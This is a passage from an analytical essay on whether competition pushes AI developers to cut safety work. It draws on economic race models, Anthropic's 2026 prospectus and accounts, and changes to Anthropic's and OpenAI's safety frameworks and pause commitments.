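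An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose both firms use the same technology, which has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 a period across the market, an unsafe one costs 500 in total, tests are perfect, and a lone early launcher later keeps 70% of the market. If both firms wait, each expects 40. A firm that launches alone expects only 36, so neither has a reason to go first. But if one launches anyway, the other expects 24 by waiting and 30 by launching, so both launch and each expects 30 instead of 40. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Unlike in the two-firm example, trust alone would be enough to prevent the race here, because a firm that is sure its rival will wait does better by waiting too.

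When testing is poor, firms can make the opposite mistake and launch too little. In the extreme case, tests reveal nothing and only a launch can show whether the technology works. With the accident cost raised to 700 and the early launcher's later market share cut to 55%, each firm would expect to gain 10 if both launched. A firm that launches alone expects to lose 16, while its rival learns from the launch and expects to gain 36. So neither launches, although both would expect to gain by launching together. Choi and colleagues only consider cases with more informative tests, but firms in those cases have the same incentive to wait for a rival to launch first. As the probability of danger rises in their model, firms first launch too early, then too little. Eventually competition changes nothing because launching early makes no sense for anyone.

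Choi and colleagues also find that a single firm should be liable for only part of the harm from an accident. Customers share the benefit of a safe product, so full liability would make the firm too cautious. If customers gain 3 for every 1 of profit and an accident does 40 of harm, the firm should be liable for 10. With two firms, even the right level of liability doesn't remove the race for market share, so they think direct regulation may be warranted.

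The crucial assumption is that withdrawing an AI system stops the harm. This is reasonable for a faulty chatbot on a company's own servers, but not for an open-weight model. It fails completely for a catastrophe, when learning from a rival's mistake would help no one.

### Competition that pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) provides the strongest formal support for the view that safety is profitable. In its economic model, one provider sells access to a language model to several firms, which build it into their own products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. An agency's reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Each agency can pay for extra safety training on its own data, and the provider can pay for training that benefits all of them.

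Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot causes fewer costly accidents per booking, so the agency can sell more, partly by taking bookings from its rivals. The agency gains from those bookings, but its rivals' losses cancel out that gain across the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each agency weighs accident costs about 2.3 times as heavily as it would if all the companies were maximising their profits together.

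Doing more than maximises industry profit is a low standard, however. If we count customers' market gains as well as profits, the right weight in that case would be 2.5, so the agencies still fall slightly short. With somewhat closer substitutes, they would exceed the right weight. This measure also leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Competition can also work against safety, because it reduces the profits from which agencies pay for it, and in some cases total investment falls.

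The provider has weaker reasons to invest in safety. In the main version of the economic model, it faces no liability or reputational damage, and it profits from safety only by charging higher fees for a safer AI model. Because it bargains over the fee with each agency separately, it captures only part of the value it creates. The agencies would collectively gain from paying it to do more, but they don't do so when they bargain separately.

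OpenAI, Anthropic and Google act as the provider when they sell access to other businesses, so the encouraging part of the result applies mainly to their customers. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce. The model supports the claim that firms invest in the safety their own customers notice, but it has no bearing on whether a developer would hold back an AI system that endangers other people.

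### Why the models disagree

| Model | Who suffers from an accident | What a firm gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | A single prize for coming first | Teams cut safety, and more teams usually raise the risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm, including any that drop out | The value of reaching AGI first | More firms means less safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms, which can see and answer each other's moves | Profit from being ahead | Firms race when danger is low and can restrain themselves when it is high |
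| Gan | Every lab | A larger part of the prize for arriving earlier | Labs race unless a rule binds them all |
| Choi and colleagues | Society, with the firm paying part | A lasting market share for launching first | Firms launch too early or too little |
| Tsoy | The application firm | More sales from a safer product | Application firms invest heavily, and the provider may not |

The models differ most in what they assume wins customers. In a race model, each unit of effort spent on safety is taken from speed, which the market rewards. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training leaves the product just as useful and makes it cheaper to run, so the market rewards safety. That assumption largely determines whether competition raises or lowers safety in a model.

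Tsoy's assumption fits safety practices that serve paying customers, while the race models' assumption fits practices that delay revenue. Competition can therefore lead the same developer to spend more on the first group and less on the second.

A profit-seeking firm slows down only when the risk to itself is large enough, so greater risk does not always make a race more alarming. The worst case for everyone else is a moderate danger to the firm combined with a large danger to outsiders, and the two-firm example began with this case.

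### What a model cannot establish

These models don't show that any real company has cut a test short. Their conclusions about behaviour follow from assumptions, and the thresholds in the two-firm example are exact only because its numbers are invented. Nobody knows how much market share OpenAI gains by releasing a month earlier, or how much an accident would cost it. Estimating those quantities requires evidence from outside the models, such as company accounts and legal cases.

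The models also simplify the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest between two identical sides, modeled on the United States and China, with safety knowledge growing at a fixed rate that neither can change. It acknowledges both assumptions as limitations. Real developers differ in size, lead and attitude to risk, and they can choose to do more safety research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

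Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit to study a bad case, but they don't find this assumption plausible. Employees and founders often care how their product affects people. Askell and colleagues add that describing companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini make a similar argument about belief in the race itself.

Even good evidence about what companies did often fits several models. If a company launches a week after its rival, it may have rushed, or it may have passed its last test that week. If it delays, it may be protecting the public, protecting its customers or waiting to see what goes wrong for someone else. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the company would have done without the rival. The best evidence for that is usually a plan or testing schedule the company wrote before the rival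 acted.

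## What company filings and accounts show about pressure to release

Frontier developers do not publish their testing schedules, but Anthropic has had to publish its accounts. On 26 October 2026 it made public its prospectus (Form S-1), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. Reuters reporters saw a draft in September, and some widely repeated figures come from that version. An amended filing of 2 November includes third-quarter results.

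### Why a delay costs Anthropic more than it saves

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the third quarter alone, revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Most of the $80.7 billion net loss that many headlines reported for Anthropic in the first half of the year had little to do with running the company. Anthropic had sold notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating result, which excludes it, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

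Pressure to release arises from the way this income and these costs respond to a delay:

1. Most customers pay by use. They accounted for about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the September draft described in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Many can cut their spending at any time, and five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, report.
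2. Customers move to new models. Models less than six months old reportedly brought in over 80% of revenue in a recent quarter.
3. Anthropic books computing power years ahead. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*.
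4. If a new model is late, revenue therefore falls short while the computing bill stays about the same.

If holding back a model cost Anthropic 10% of one quarter's revenue (an invented figure), it would lose $1.7 billion in revenue at the third quarter's level. It would save about $0.13 billion in fees to the cloud companies that resell its Claude models. Those companies handled 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and, by Reuters' estimate, kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025. Anthropic's operating loss would therefore grow by nearly $1.6 billion.

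The delay would cost Anthropic much less if it instead rented all its computing by the hour and the bill fell in proportion to sales. Computing came to 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would save another $0.9 billion and lose only about $0.6 billion. The same delay would cost about two and a half times as much if Anthropic had booked its computing ahead.

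That comparison probably overstates the difference. Part of the computing bill is for research and training, and that part wouldn't shrink with sales under any contract. The booked machines also wouldn't stand idle during a delay. Anthropic lists a shortage of computing power among its main risks, so it could use spare capacity for research, including safety tests.

The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of revenue that comes from recent models is only an upper limit on the share that a delay puts at risk. The true share is probably much lower. When a developer releases a better model at a similar price, customers switch because it is available, but many of them would have kept paying for the old one. In a company growing this fast, much of the revenue in any quarter is new anyway.

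The third quarter of 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic's models had fallen behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus for his newsletter thezvi, writes that people disliked several Claude releases while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), more than double the first quarter's. In the third quarter, growth slowed to 47%, though revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz mentions that the slowdown could also be because customers use less computing in the summer, and growth rates tend to fall as a company gets bigger. Falling behind for a few months seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth without driving away its existing business.

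### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $54.6 billion to $895.4 billion, in large part because they count different contracts over different periods. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against comparing Reuters' $518 billion, from the September draft, with the $807 billion that newspapers calculated from the public filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) repeats a narrower count by Business Insider, and Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) gives the minimum payments.

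| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | Hosting and computing that Anthropic could not cancel at the end of 2025 (September draft) | Business Standard |
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or guaranteed minimum spending through June 2030 | IBTimes UK |
| About $417 billion | Future minimum payments, mostly for equipment, data-centre leases and cloud services | Outlook Business |
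| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it payable regardless of use (September draft) | IBTimes UK |
| About $637 billion | Named contracts with seven suppliers, added together | Kahawatungu |
| Up to $807 billion | Listed contracts at their highest value, including some that are conditional or cancellable | Muppidi and Hirsch |
| $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases in the amended filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure | The Tech Portal |

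One of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX shows how much a tally of "commitments" depends on the counting method. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus, which lists the deal at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to cancel on ninety days' notice. Muppidi and Hirsch write that Anthropic can give notice from 2027. From January 2027, the deal will cost about $36 billion more if it runs its full course, or about $4 billion if Anthropic gives notice that month. Both figures are correct, and a tally could include either.

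The payments due soon are much more useful for judging the pressure on a particular release than the large totals, which stretch over a decade or more. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it has to grow just to cover these payments, before the company pays its staff or resellers. I know of no better evidence in the accounts for the view that revenue pressure pushes a developer to release.

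However, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could have met commitments at that rate for nearly two years without earning anything, so it could afford to hold a model back for a few months.

Anthropic also chose these obligations, many of them recently. It signed the Amazon agreement in April 2026 and the SpaceX agreements between May and October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). By then it had been warning about the dangers of AI for years. When executives say they can't afford to slow down, part of the reason may be that they signed contracts expecting not to.

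### How long a lead lasts

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of its rivals, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but said the lead could be brief. Mowshowitz wrote that the lead had slipped by the third quarter. By late October, he considered Anthropic clearly ahead again with Claude Opus 5.5, though perhaps only until OpenAI's next models. These are commentators' judgements about which product is most useful, and customers act on such judgements, though a benchmark might rank the products differently.

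Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which restored its lead, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes the model as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI. The race models would predict that a company keeps releasing new models when it wants a common rule for all developers but no such rule exists.

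The shorter a developer's lead, the larger the share of it that a delay uses up. If a rival will release a better model in three months regardless, a developer that waits a month to release its own loses a third of its time in the lead. Once overtaken, it may have to cut prices to keep its customers. Open-weight models also limit prices, because many companies can host the same model and compete to sell it for little more than it costs to run. A developer can charge a high price for a closed model only until an open-weight model does the job about as well.

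Delay shortens that profitable period if open-weight developers improve independently of the models others release, because each month of extra testing is then a month of high prices lost. But if they learn mainly by studying released models, as the leakage that Arbel and Tokson describe would suggest, delaying a release also delays the imitations, and the developer earns the same money later.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's main resellers, but they are also its suppliers and rivals, and Google and Amazon are major investors. According to Alba and colleagues, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the three companies can see its pricing and might favour their own models. A customer who buys Claude through an existing cloud account can presumably try another model there without much trouble.

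Yet customers have not acted as if they were about to leave. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left. That figure covers a year of extraordinary demand for AI, so it doesn't measure how loyal customers would be in a flat market. But it makes it harder to believe that a few weeks' delay would be ruinous.

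### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

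Shareholders who lose money can sue a company for hiding a danger, but they have a harder time winning if the prospectus disclosed it, so lawyers prefer to list too much. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, finds the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation on the same list as human extinction. Readers can't tell from the length of the list how likely Anthropic thinks any of these dangers are.

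The State of AI makes the opposite point, that Anthropic once risked little by talking about existential risk and even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability. That is true, but companies are mostly liable for omitting or misdescribing a risk. A risk factor is good evidence that management knew of a danger by a certain date, but weak evidence of what it intends to do about it. The revenue figures and signed contracts are more reliable because they describe things that have already happened and that other people can check.

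Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic writes little about the risks to everyone else. This is to be expected in a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, but it illustrates an externality. Harm to outsiders appears in the filing mainly as a risk to the company, through lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. Anthropic also warns that an accident with any developer's frontier model could provoke a backlash against the whole industry. In the two-firm example, a shared loss of this kind made racing worse for both firms without giving either a reason to slow down.

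Anthropic claims in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals, and that the market will reward trustworthy systems. These claims closely match the two accounts of commercial incentives. Anthropic also cautions that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain.

Both claims can be true, because safety practices that delay revenue can make a company lose its lead even if customers pay for other kinds of safety. But Anthropic has a reason to make each claim whether or not it is true, since the first protects it from lawsuits and the second helps sell shares. Neither claim includes an estimate of how much business safety wins or loses. Evidence from customers is needed to show whether they pay for safety.

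The prospectus also describes a cost of releasing too early. Some capabilities may become apparent only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). This is the company's own accident cost, called L in the two-firm example. Anthropic has not given investors an estimate of it.

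Pressure on safety testing could also come from Anthropic's own plans. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that AI's contribution to its research could speed progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

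Suppose a full evaluation takes six weeks. That is less than a quarter of the time between models if a new one is ready every six months, but nearly half if one is ready every three. Delaying release wouldn't necessarily help, because the company could already be using the untested model internally to develop the next one. Flaws might then pass from one model to the next, and Anthropic says these could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

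Anthropic also warns in its list of risks that competitive pressure could draw it away from its mission and damage its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Companies rarely put such a warning in writing, though a careful lawyer would have included it even if nobody at Anthropic expected this to happen.

### Safety's share of the computing

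A developer's spending should reveal more than its warnings do. Anthropic has said that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week of July 2026. OpenAI has said it is shifting 5–10% of its computing to safety. These figures don't establish that the two companies make a similar effort or that OpenAI makes a slightly greater one.

We can't compare Anthropic's figure, which is a level, with OpenAI's, which is a change, without knowing OpenAI's starting point. The figures may also be shares of different totals. If a developer uses 40 units of computing for research and 60 to serve customers, 6% of its research computing is 2.4 units, whereas 5–10% of all its computing is 5 to 10 units. A single week may also be unrepresentative, and a planned shift may not happen in full.

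The companies also have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less dangerous and easier to sell, so one company might record it as safety research and another as product development. Without a shared definition, each can report a higher share of safety work by reclassifying work it already does.

Even a perfect measure of the computing a company devotes to safety would miss the safety practices that cost the most. Holding back a finished model for two months could lose a developer billions of dollars in sales while using hardly any computing. Restricting a model to a few trusted customers could also reduce sales while using little computing. A company could therefore devote a large share of its computing to safety and never delay a launch, or delay launches while devoting little computing to safety.

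### Who can overrule the shareholders

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to release anything. Its share structure, as Mowshowitz and The Tech Portal describe it, gives control to other people.

| Shares | Who holds them | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other investors | The remaining votes on ordinary matters |
| Class F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues |
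| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | The election of four of the seven directors |
| Class E | Employees, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters |
| Class N | Holders including Google and Amazon | No votes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its public purpose ahead of quarterly profits. This gives them a legal defense if investors complain that delaying a model for safety reasons lowered the share price, but it doesn't require them to delay.

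CNA reports that the founders decide by majority vote how to use their Class F share, which means that four people can direct most of the votes on ordinary matters. Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would gain real control only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the Trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. If he is right, the main protection against commercial pressure is the founders' judgement.

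On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces the message. The promise is easier to keep because Anthropic's shareholders can't replace him if keeping it costs them money, as shareholders at many listed companies could. The company had already disclosed a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns.

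But nobody outside the company can hold the founders to the promise either. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic commits to accepting outside evaluators but refuses to slow frontier AI development on its own. The two positions are compatible if Amodei means only that Anthropic will finish its own safety checks however fast the industry moves, but they would conflict if those checks took so long that Anthropic fell behind.

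Control over votes does not remove other commercial pressures. Anthropic will need more capital if it keeps adding computing power, and its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, so many of them have a personal interest in the share price. The founders, however, have to wait up to a year to sell, so they have little reason to rush out a model for a brief jump in the share price.

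### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Investors reacted sharply to signs of slower growth before the listing. In October, some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, The Straits Times reports. Technology shares were falling generally at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was specific to Anthropic. But executives would have learned that a disappointing quarter can lower a company's valuation.

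Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its initial public offering, above the range it had proposed, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. Axios had suggested in June that investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. They may have, since nobody knows what the shares would have fetched otherwise, but the founders' control and the company's public purpose didn't deter buyers.

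Anthropic's stock market listing probably both eases and adds to the pressure to release. The company received about $79.4 billion from the offering, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares to chip and technology companies. It could use that money to survive a long delay. It could equally spend it on more computing power, which would raise the revenue it needs. It will also have to report its results every quarter to shareholders who can't outvote the founders but can sell their shares.

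OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is now seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it had expected. OpenAI still needs to impress investors while it stays private, and a strong new model would be an obvious way to do so.

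Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't check whether its costs are fixed as far ahead as Anthropic's, or whether its revenue depends as heavily on new models.

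## How safety frameworks changed under competition

Outsiders can read OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, though not OpenAI's accounts. Both companies have revised their frameworks while competing for the same customers. Comparing the versions shows which promises a company stopped making, when, and what reason it gave. These changes are good evidence of what the company will let others hold it to, but weaker evidence of how it behaves.

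### From a test result to a release decision

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. One of its capability thresholds concerns a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood before 2026, the company handled a new model roughly like this:

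1. Staff tested how much the model could help with such a weapon.
2. If its abilities were far enough below the threshold, Anthropic could release it with ordinary safeguards, which it called the ASL-2 Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level).
3. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic had to add the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters on requests and answers, special access for vetted users, a continuing search for ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters).
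4. Meanwhile, staff tested the model again to confirm that it didn't need anything stronger than ASL-3.
5. Anthropic could release the model once it had installed the safeguards and finished the second round of tests.

Crossing a threshold therefore makes a model more expensive to sell rather than keeping it off the market, and the extra cost depends mostly on the state of safety engineering. If the filters already exist, the company might lose a few days of sales. If they need two months of work, it loses two months. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the rule amounts to an indefinite pause.

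OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, according to The Decoder. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In both companies, someone responsible for revenue also helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

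### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its revisions, which makes its framework unusually easy to follow.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | First version |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A general case that a model is far from a threshold replaces fixed tests; full testing every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
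| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two AI research thresholds instead of one; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No unconditional promise to pause; new safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clearer AI research threshold; a reminder that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
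| May 2026 | 3.3 | Narrower definition of the threshold for novel weapons |

Several of these changes made the policy easier to follow, and Anthropic had a technical reason for each. It lengthened the testing interval after finishing a round of tests three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. It gave up fixed tests because they might miss new dangers or be too cautious. These reasons are respectable, but an outsider can check the result of a fixed test against the rule, while the strictness of a "case" that a model is far from a threshold depends on the people who accept it.

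Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. In February, the threshold covered a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team build a weapon far deadlier than Covid-19. By July, it covered a model that could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that significantly helps the team but can't replace the specialist would meet only the February definition. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. The practical effect may be small, because Anthropic's plan at this threshold is mostly to extend the ASL-3 protections it already has.

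Other revisions added checks, such as the Trust's say over outside reviewers. By July, Anthropic had also promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public risk reports. But the July version promises unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas the February version promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

### The promise to pause

The change in version 3.0 matters more than any of those. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it fell short. Semafor calls this a binary trigger. The commitment, which Anthropic had reaffirmed in October 2024, applied regardless of what rivals were doing.

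Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". This repeats the "someone else will" argument that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

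Anthropic also gives a reason unrelated to competitors. It says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need, and that a fixed list of controls had proved too rigid. This is a reason to replace the list with a requirement for a convincing safety argument, which Anthropic did. But only the point about competitors supports dropping the promise to wait until someone has made that argument.

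Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap between the two is widest for AI that can automate AI research. For AI at that level, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to show that even attackers backed by the most powerful states are unlikely to steal its models. Anthropic's own plan is to fund and complete ambitious security research projects. A company could complete those projects and still have models that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

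At the lower weapons threshold, by contrast, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what anyone else does. It had already built those protections when it wrote version 3.0. For most of the unconditional promises that remained, the company already knew what compliance would require.

Anthropic also took on the duty of publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. One goal was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the goal was specific enough that missing it would have been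 embarrassing.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.0 keeps the promise to delay in an appendix, where it depends on what competitors are doing. The last row of this table is based on what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
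| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and lacks strong safeguards | Nothing about delay |

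A "highly capable" model is one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead, which limits both when it must wait and for how long. Suppose its closest rival is four months behind, and a convincing safety argument would take six months to prepare. Anthropic would start by waiting, but after two or three months it might decide that its remaining lead was no longer significant. It could then release the model with the argument half finished, because the promise would no longer require a delay, however dangerous the model was.

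Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. With gaps that small, "clear evidence" that no rival will soon catch up would be hard to find. The most likely situation is the one in the last row, which the race models also describe.

The promise to match careful competitors resembles the understanding that would let the two firms in the earlier example both stay careful. But if two close rivals adopted this rule, it would allow each to be careful because the other was, or each to be careless because it had no evidence that the other was careful. To reach the first outcome, one of them has to be careful first and be able to prove it. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

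Readers of version 3.0 worried that it left no room for pausing in other circumstances. By July, the appendix included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't list. The statement leaves that option open but doesn't commit the company to pausing.

### OpenAI's exception for less careful rivals

OpenAI had made its own framework conditional on rivals ten months before version 3.0. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions. OpenAI would first:

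- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Requiring OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly is valuable because outsiders would know that it had used the exception. The other requirements are looser than they look. OpenAI doesn't say what its safeguards must be more protective than, though it presumably means the rival's. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 2, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 3 and still be more protective.

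The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but it becomes easier to meet when a rival behaves badly. Once people can get dangerous help from the rival's model, OpenAI can argue that the same help from its own model adds little risk. The argument is sometimes right, but it is weaker if OpenAI's model is better at the task or has more users, or if the rival later fixes its filters and leaves OpenAI's model as the only one without safeguards. Management has the final say on whether the condition is met, and it would also gain from deciding that it is.

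Anthropic uses the same kind of reasoning in version 3.0, under the name "marginal risk analysis", but sets requirements for using it. If the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to explain in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

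OpenAI starts from a requirement that it may relax when a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic starts from its own plans and accepts stricter duties when its competitors are careful or far behind. OpenAI's default is stronger on paper because the company has to announce and defend any exception it uses. Anthropic doesn't have to announce anything when the conditions for a delay aren't met.

Fortune (2025) reports complaints about the clause on rivals in OpenAI's 2025 revision, and about a change that made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, to test models for their ability to spread disinformation. But OpenAI also began to publish reports on its safeguards alongside its existing reports on capabilities.

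Both companies have since written separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the company's released models and, for risks that involve getting around oversight, some models it uses only internally. These documents are harder to abandon than voluntary ones, but companies have a strong incentive to include only what the law requires.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

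Anthropic's new rules faced a serious test within nine months. On 26 October 2026, in its original prospectus, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

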